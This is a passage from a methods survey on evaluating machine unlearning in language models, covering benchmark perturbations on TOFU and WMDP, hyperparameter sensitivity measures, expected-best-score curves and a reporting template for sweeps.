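Another approach is to keep the unlearned model the same and change the questions slightly. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Position* with TOFU and WMDP, using changes an ordinary user might make by accident.

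One test on TOFU combined two questions in a single prompt, one about an author the model should forget and one about an author it should remember. A retrained model gets only the first wrong. ECO and a method that trains the model to decline had both done well when the questions were asked separately, but they often refused to answer either question in the combined prompt. Gradient ascent had lower scores on the retained questions to begin with, but pairing the questions hardly affected it.

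On WMDP, they changed the general-knowledge questions used to check whether unlearning had damaged the model, replacing one wrong answer with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the material to be forgotten. The right answer was still among the options, and the original model generally did slightly better on the changed questions. After RMU, the model's accuracy on them was 28 points lower overall than on the unchanged questions, and nearly 30 points lower on college biology. A version of RMU with extra training against attacks did worse than random guessing in every subject tested.

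These drops alone don't show whether the settings or the methods caused them. Thaker and colleagues ran gradient ascent and the refusal method for one epoch with TOFU's default settings, and did not retune any method for the altered questions. RMU disrupts the model's processing of hazardous text, so a hazardous term among the answers may well cause problems at any setting strong enough to work. Confirming this would require a hyperparameter sweep on the altered questions.

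In other cases the method had fitted a feature of the benchmark. ECO uses a classifier to detect questions about forgotten material. The WMDP test software begins each question with a sentence naming its subject. The word "college" appears in many of the general-knowledge subjects but in none of the hazardous ones, so the classifier could separate them perfectly. Without that sentence, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37%, which is worse than guessing.

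Even a held-out half of a benchmark may not reveal this kind of problem, because new questions in a familiar format are a much easier test than a new format. Thaker and colleagues trained a classifier on half of the multiple-choice questions and used it to block hazardous ones. The model's accuracy on WMDP biology was then 31.7% on the unseen half and 32.8% on all the questions. But a classifier trained on WMDP's documents was no better than chance at recognising the benchmark's questions.

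Later benchmarks have included such changes from the start. Chew and colleagues use new images in GEMMU, and Diamant and colleagues added safe questions to WMDP. On Zephyr-7B, the published RMU model lost only about one point on MMLU but 51 points on the safe biology questions, from 98% to 47%. For ELM on Llama-3-8B, the corresponding losses in computer security were 6 and 59 points.

Here too, the prompt format affected the results, and it changed whether ELM or RMU looked less damaging. After unlearning with ELM, Zephyr-7B answered 28% of the safe biology questions correctly, but 93% when a few similar questions with their answers came first. With RMU, adding those examples lowered accuracy from 47% to 25%.

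Evaluators also choose seeds and settings for their tests, and Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that these choices can change conclusions about how well safeguards survive further training.

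## How to report sensitivity to settings

Readers need the results of the whole sweep to judge how much a published score depends on the settings. Researchers can report these results in several ways, each of which can make a method look more or less stable than it is.

### Plotting forgetting against retention

The most direct way to report sensitivity is to plot each configuration as a point, with forgetting on one axis and retained ability on the other. Readers can then see whether the best run is one of many similar runs or an isolated success.

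*Forget What Comes Next* uses plots of this kind to compare seven methods on eight tasks. The seven include its own method, PINT, which trains a model so that its internal state carries less information about the next word of the forgotten text. The comparison covers about 2,400 configurations, or about 43 for each method and task, and took roughly 2,000 hours of computing on H100 GPUs.

To rank the methods, the paper reduces each plot to one number. It rescales forgetting so that the original model scores 0 and the target, such as the retrained reference, scores 1. It measures utility as a share of the original model's and caps both measures at 1. If $U(f)$ is the best utility among configurations that forget at least as much as $f$, the number is the area under the frontier,

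$$\text{area} = \int_0^1 U(f)\,df.$$

A method that reaches the target without losing utility scores 1. PINT averaged 0.95, and no other method averaged more than 0.90.

The frontier is still a best case, because each point on it beat other configurations. Extra trials can only push it outwards, so a method with more trials has an advantage. All methods shared one random seed, so some points may be on the frontier by luck. The frontier also doesn't show how many runs failed. Two methods can have the same frontier even if one has thirty runs close to it and the other has three, so a paper should plot the runs below the frontier too.

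The area has another weakness when a model can forget too much. $U(f)$ includes configurations that forget more than $f$, and the cap scores forgetting beyond the target the same as hitting it exactly. A model that forgets far more than the retrained reference therefore gets full credit.

The choice of axes also matters. On the MUSE news articles, every method lost at least a third of its utility before it answered questions about the articles as poorly as the reference did. When the same runs were measured by word-for-word reproduction instead, PINT reached the reference's level with 91% of its utility intact, gradient ascent with 83% and RMU with 68%.

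### The share of configurations that meet a target

A simpler summary is the share of configurations that reach a target, such as extraction strength below 0.1 on the forget set while keeping at least 90% of the original score on the retain set.

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a researcher draws nine random configurations for each of two methods and gives each run one score from 0 to 1 that combines forgetting and retention. Higher is better. The sorted scores are:

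- Method A: 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55, 0.80
- Method B: 0.55, 0.58, 0.60, 0.60, 0.62, 0.63, 0.65, 0.66, 0.68

A has the better best run, 0.80 against 0.68. B has the better median, 0.62 against 0.30. The success share depends on the target:

| Target | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.50 | 2 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| At least 0.60 | 1 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| At least 0.70 | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

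A researcher who chose the target after seeing these scores could make either method win, so researchers have to fix the target in advance. The target should also be attainable. Yang and Yeung's first limits were so strict that even retrained reference models almost always failed them. Where a reference model exists, testing the target on it before the sweep begins is worthwhile.

The success share also gives a rough estimate of how many trials a search will take. If a share $s$ of configurations succeeds, the chance that at least one of $n$ random trials succeeds is $1-(1-s)^n$. For a 95% chance of reaching 0.60, a developer would need two trials with B and 26 with A. These figures are rough because nine runs are too few to estimate a share precisely. The 95% confidence interval for A's share runs from under 1% to 48%.

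Partohaghighi and colleagues report success shares for their image-classifier method and for AGU, the older method it extends. They varied the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.003 and counted the runs in which the largest difference from the retrained reference's predictions fell to 0.22 or less. Their method did much better, but the reported figures are inconsistent. The results give two shares for each method, 84% and 77% for theirs and 12% and 18% for AGU, although the definition allows only one. As described, AGU had 15 runs (three learning rates with five seeds each), which can't produce a share of 12% or 18%. AGU's average difference was also below 0.22 at every learning rate, which is hard to reconcile with so few runs reaching the target.

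Even if the figures were consistent, this would be a weak test of stability, because the learning rates span only a factor of ten around 0.001, the value used in the main experiments.

### The expected best score after n trials

A developer with time for three runs needs to know how good the best of three is likely to be. Suppose a researcher has scores from $N$ random configurations, sorted from $x_{(1)}$, the lowest, to $x_{(N)}$, the highest. There are $\binom{N}{n}$ ways to pick $n$ of them. The $i$-th lowest score is the best of the group when the other $n-1$ all come from the $i-1$ scores below it. The average best score over all possible groups is therefore

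$$\hat\theta_n = \sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\; x_{(i)}.$$

Nine scores can form 84 groups of three. The highest score is the best in 28 of them, the second-highest in 21, the third-highest in 15, and so on. For method A, the best score in a group is 0.55 on average.

| Trials | Expected best, A | Expected best, B | Chance that A's best beats B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 11% |
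| 2 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 44% |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 56% |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 67% |
| 9 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 100% |

A overtakes B only at six trials. If the scores are reliable, B is the better choice for someone who can run three trials, and A for someone who can run nine.

A's lead depends entirely on the run that scored 0.80. If that configuration scored 0.66 when repeated, A would not overtake B at any number of trials in the table. The researcher would learn more from repeating this one run than from further analysis of the existing 18 scores.

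The average can also misrepresent a typical search. A's median best score is 0.55 with four trials and rises to 0.80 with five, because more than half of all groups of five include the top run. A therefore overtakes B at five trials by the median, instead of six by the average. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) finds advantages in plotting the median.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) introduced these curves to research on language models in *Show Your Work*. They tested two programs that sort film reviews by how favourable they are, running each with 50 random configurations. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, had the higher expected score in searches of up to about ten trials, and a neural network did better in longer searches. Reporting only the best run of each would have hidden logistic regression's advantage in short searches.

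Unlike the formula above, theirs allows the same run to be picked more than once, so it gives the $i$-th lowest score a weight of $(i/N)^n - ((i-1)/N)^n$. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this makes the estimate too low on average and derived the corrected weights. In the invented example, the older formula gives A an expected best of 0.70 after nine trials, although the best of A's nine runs scored 0.80. It also has A overtaking B at eight trials instead of six.

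Tang and colleagues also tested the common practice of resampling the observed scores many times to put error bars on the curve. In their simulations, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only about 70% of the time at 20 trials. Resampling provides no information about how well untried configurations would perform.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) defended their original formula in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*. In simulations with 30 runs, it had the smallest average squared error. They also ran 100 configurations of each of two text classifiers, then repeatedly drew 15 to 30 results per classifier and checked which classifier each formula ranked higher. The corrected formula ranked the worse classifier higher more often, because its estimates varied more between samples. They therefore recommend the original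 formula despite its bias. However, they counted wrong rankings only where $n$ equals the number of runs available. The corrected estimate is then the highest score observed, so a single lucky run has more influence than at any smaller $n$.

The two formulas give similar results when $n$ is much smaller than $N$, so a paper can end its curve well before $N$. It can also release the scores so that readers can apply either formula.

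Later papers study how many runs a reliable curve needs. *Show Your Work with Confidence* derives confidence bands that hold for the whole curve at once and make no assumption about how the scores are distributed. These bands can be very wide. In one example from *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025), bands from 48 trials were uninformative for searches of more than eight trials. That paper assumes that scores follow a simple pattern near the best settings, which gives narrower bands that extend past 48 trials. This assumption may not hold for unlearning, since a small change in a setting can turn a nearly intact model into one that outputs gibberish. Most unlearning sweeps have fewer than 48 trials per method, so their curves are probably informative only for short searches.

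The calculation also assumes that the researcher draws configurations at random. If each choice depends on earlier results, the order of the trials matters, and the formula doesn't describe what another search would find. The curve estimates the best selection score, which partly reflects luck, so it doesn't replace a test on new data.

### One setting for every task

None of these tools shows whether a developer can reuse the same settings on the next request. Research on reinforcement learning, which trains programs through rewards, has a measure for this. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, compare tuning for each task separately with using one configuration for all of them. If $s_t(h)$ is the score of configuration $h$ on task $t$, and there are $T$ tasks, the sensitivity is

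$$\Phi = \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_h s_t(h)}_{\text{tuned for each task}} \;-\; \underbrace{\max_h \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t(h)}_{\text{best single configuration}}.$$

Scores on different tasks need a common scale. Adkins and colleagues set the 5th percentile of all results on a task to 0 and the 95th percentile to 1.

Suppose the researcher in the invented example also runs every configuration on a second forget set. A's best configuration on the first set scores 0.80 there but only 0.20 on the second. Another configuration scores 0.40 on the first set and 0.70 on the second, which is A's best score on the second set and gives A's highest average, 0.55. Tuned separately for each set, A averages 0.75, so its sensitivity is 0.75 minus 0.55, or 0.20. B's best scores on the two sets are 0.68 and 0.66, which average 0.67. The single configuration with B's highest average scores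 0.65 and 0.66, which average 0.655, so B's sensitivity is 0.015. A is better than B only if the developer retunes for every request instead of keeping the same settings.

Adkins and colleagues plot the separately tuned score against sensitivity. Subtracting the sensitivity from that score gives the score of the best single configuration. A change to a method therefore improves the best single configuration's score only if it raises the separately tuned score by more than it raises sensitivity.

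They used the measure to test six modifications of PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. For each version, they ran 625 configurations on five simulated bodies that learn to move, with 200 runs per configuration. None of the modifications both raised the tuned score and lowered sensitivity. Three raised the tuned score, but two of these increased sensitivity by more than they raised the score, so their best single configuration did worse than that of the original PPO. Both would have looked like improvements if only tuned scores had been compared.

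A related measure counts how many settings need retuning. It starts from the best single configuration and finds the smallest number of settings a user must change per task to reach 95% of the score from tuning each task separately. This distinguishes methods with one sensitive setting from those in which every setting matters. For some versions of PPO, tuning three of the four settings was enough, while others kept improving with each additional setting tuned.

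Noise alone can make a method look sensitive. Suppose all $n$ configurations are equally good on every task, with independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Choosing the best for each task inflates the first term by $\sigma e_n$, where $e_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. Averaging over tasks reduces the noise, so the second term rises by only $\sigma e_n/\sqrt{T}$. The measured sensitivity is then

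$$\sigma e_n\left(1-\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}\right)$$

on average, even though the true value is zero. With 27 configurations, five tasks and $\sigma = 0.03$, this is about 0.033. The 200 runs per configuration kept this error small for PPO, but few unlearning studies could afford so many.

*The Cell Must Go On* (2025) contains a clear sign of this problem. It tuned reinforcement learning algorithms on versions of a simple video game and tested the chosen settings on other versions. For one algorithm, SAC, settings chosen on another version sometimes did better than those chosen on the version being tested. This could not happen if the scores were precise and the candidate settings were the same. The paper acknowledges that three seeds per configuration were too few.

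The choice of tasks and configurations can also distort measured sensitivity. Adkins and colleagues warn that adding easy tasks, on which every configuration does well, can make a method look less sensitive. They also discarded configurations that broke down in more than 10% of runs and averaged the rest over the runs that finished. An unlearning study should not copy these exclusions, because a collapsed model is one of the main failures it needs to report.

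The results of Muizz and colleagues on three image datasets allow a similar calculation. With settings chosen on the other two datasets instead of each dataset's own best settings, the average distance from the retrained model increased by about 21 points for SSD, 38 for LFSSD and 1.2 for UnAct. This test is stricter than the formula above, whose single configuration is chosen using all the tasks, so on the same data the formula can give a smaller loss but never a larger one.

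A paper can also report which settings matter most. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) uses rank correlation, which measures how closely the ranking of results follows the ranking of each setting's values. On 54 Atari video games, the learning rate had the most influence for every algorithm. On 57 tasks involving continuous movement, the most important setting varied more, and tuning only the learning rate and a few other standard settings could miss it. Rank correlation can also miss very important settings, which is a concern for unlearning. If a setting works best in the middle of its range and fails at both ends, the correlation can be close to zero.

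### What a sweep costs

Researchers can produce many of these reports without extra computation, because they have already done the runs while tuning. They need more computation when they have to tune baselines they would otherwise have run once, or repeat the sweep on other tasks.

*Forget What Comes Next* reports training and evaluation times for each of its seven methods. The table shows the sum of the two and the time it would take to run 27 configurations of every method.

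| Task and hardware | One run, gradient difference | One run, NPO | 27 runs of all seven methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 400 questions, one H200 GPU | 3.6 minutes | 4.4 minutes | 13 GPU-hours |
| WMDP, computer security, two A100 GPUs | 32 minutes | 45 minutes | 207 GPU-hours |
| MUSE, news articles, two A100 GPUs | 44 minutes | 85 minutes | 329 GPU-hours |

If a GPU-hour costs $3, these sweeps cost about $40, $620 and $990. The TOFU model has one billion parameters, and the other two have seven billion each. Costs also depend on the set-up. On the same TOFU task, with a model of the same size, Yang and colleagues needed about 13 minutes to run gradient difference once with its full evaluation, nearly four times as long as a run in the TOFU sweep.

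Evaluation can take longer than unlearning, and it accounts for 84% of the TOFU time in the table. Yang and colleagues needed 2.67 minutes to compute all their measures for a one-billion-parameter model but only three seconds for extraction strength alone. A researcher can therefore score every configuration with a quick measure and run the full evaluation on a few, as long as the paper states which evaluation each run received. Limiting full evaluations matters even more when a language model grades the answers, because grading 27 configurations at the $180 per evaluation that Yüce and colleagues paid would cost almost $4,900 per method.

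The compute required is therefore a weak reason to leave baselines untuned on TOFU, but a better one for large models. Repeating every configuration with three seeds would triple the figures in the table, and testing on several forget sets would multiply them again. A team that can do only a few runs on a large model can publish a full sweep on a smaller one and state how many runs the large model had. The small sweep is evidence of how the method behaves in general, but good settings may not carry over between sizes, so it can't be relied on to choose settings for the large model.

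### Does only the best case matter?

A developer who applies unlearning will tune it, and for a single request may legitimately tune it on the data to be forgotten. On this view, A's 0.80 is the relevant result, and its eight worse runs are just part of the search that found it.

This is a good argument against judging methods by their median or average over all configurations, since nobody would release a typical bad run. But the developer still has to find the good configuration. With three random trials, only one search in three would include A's best configuration, and the other two would end with a score of 0.55 or less. The expected-best curve shows what score a search of a given length is likely to achieve.

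The best run matters most to a developer with a large budget and a reliable way to recognise a good model. It matters less to a company that handles many small deletion requests, because the company has to repeat the search for each one. A paper can serve both by reporting the best run, the curve, and the result at default settings.

### How the choice of range can fake stability

Most of these measures depend on which configurations the researcher tries. If the researcher had tried only the three best configurations for A, A's median would have been 0.55 instead of 0.30. Centring the range on a value already known to work also raises the median, which can make the method look robust.

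A range can also be too wide. Suppose someone adds nine configurations to method B with learning rates so low that the model doesn't change, and each scores zero. B's median falls from 0.62 to 0.275, its success share at a target of 0.60 falls from 78% to 39%, and its expected best of three falls from 0.66 to 0.57, even though the method is the same. Its best run is still 0.68 and its forget-versus-retain frontier barely changes, so adding bad configurations distorts those two measures the least.

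No range of settings is neutral, but a researcher can use the same rule to choose the range for every method. *Forget What Comes Next* extends each range until the runs span the whole trade-off. This rule is a good starting point, though a test of stability should keep extending the range until the damage is obvious.

It also helps to report the width of the successful range. If a method reaches the target at every learning rate tested from $10^{-5}$ to $4\times10^{-5}$, the successful range spans a factor of four. Testing more useless rates outside that range doesn't change this number, but it does depend on the other settings and on how finely the sweep covers the range. If researchers release every run, readers can also recalculate the success share and the curve for the part of the range they consider plausible.

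### A reporting template

Dodge and colleagues (2019) checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language processing conference and found that none reported everything on their list of recommended details. A short template makes omissions easier to spot. The one below is filled in for an invented study of a new method and two baselines.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Range and reason | Learning rate from $10^{-6}$, where the model barely changed, to $10^{-3}$, where it wrote gibberish; retain weight from 0.5 to 8, a factor of four either side of the published value |
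| Trials per method | 27 random configurations for each of the three methods, plus six earlier trials of the new method |
| Selection rule and data | Highest harmonic mean of forgetting and utility on 400 questions about 20 TOFU authors; no retrained reference used |
| Default-setting result | 0.41 with settings fixed before the sweep |
| Held-out result | 0.52 on 20 other authors with the chosen settings unchanged, against 0.63 on the authors used for tuning |
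| Seeds | Chosen configuration: three trained models with three unlearning runs each; all others: one run |
| All runs released | One file with the settings, seed, forget score and retain score of every run, including those that crashed or collapsed |
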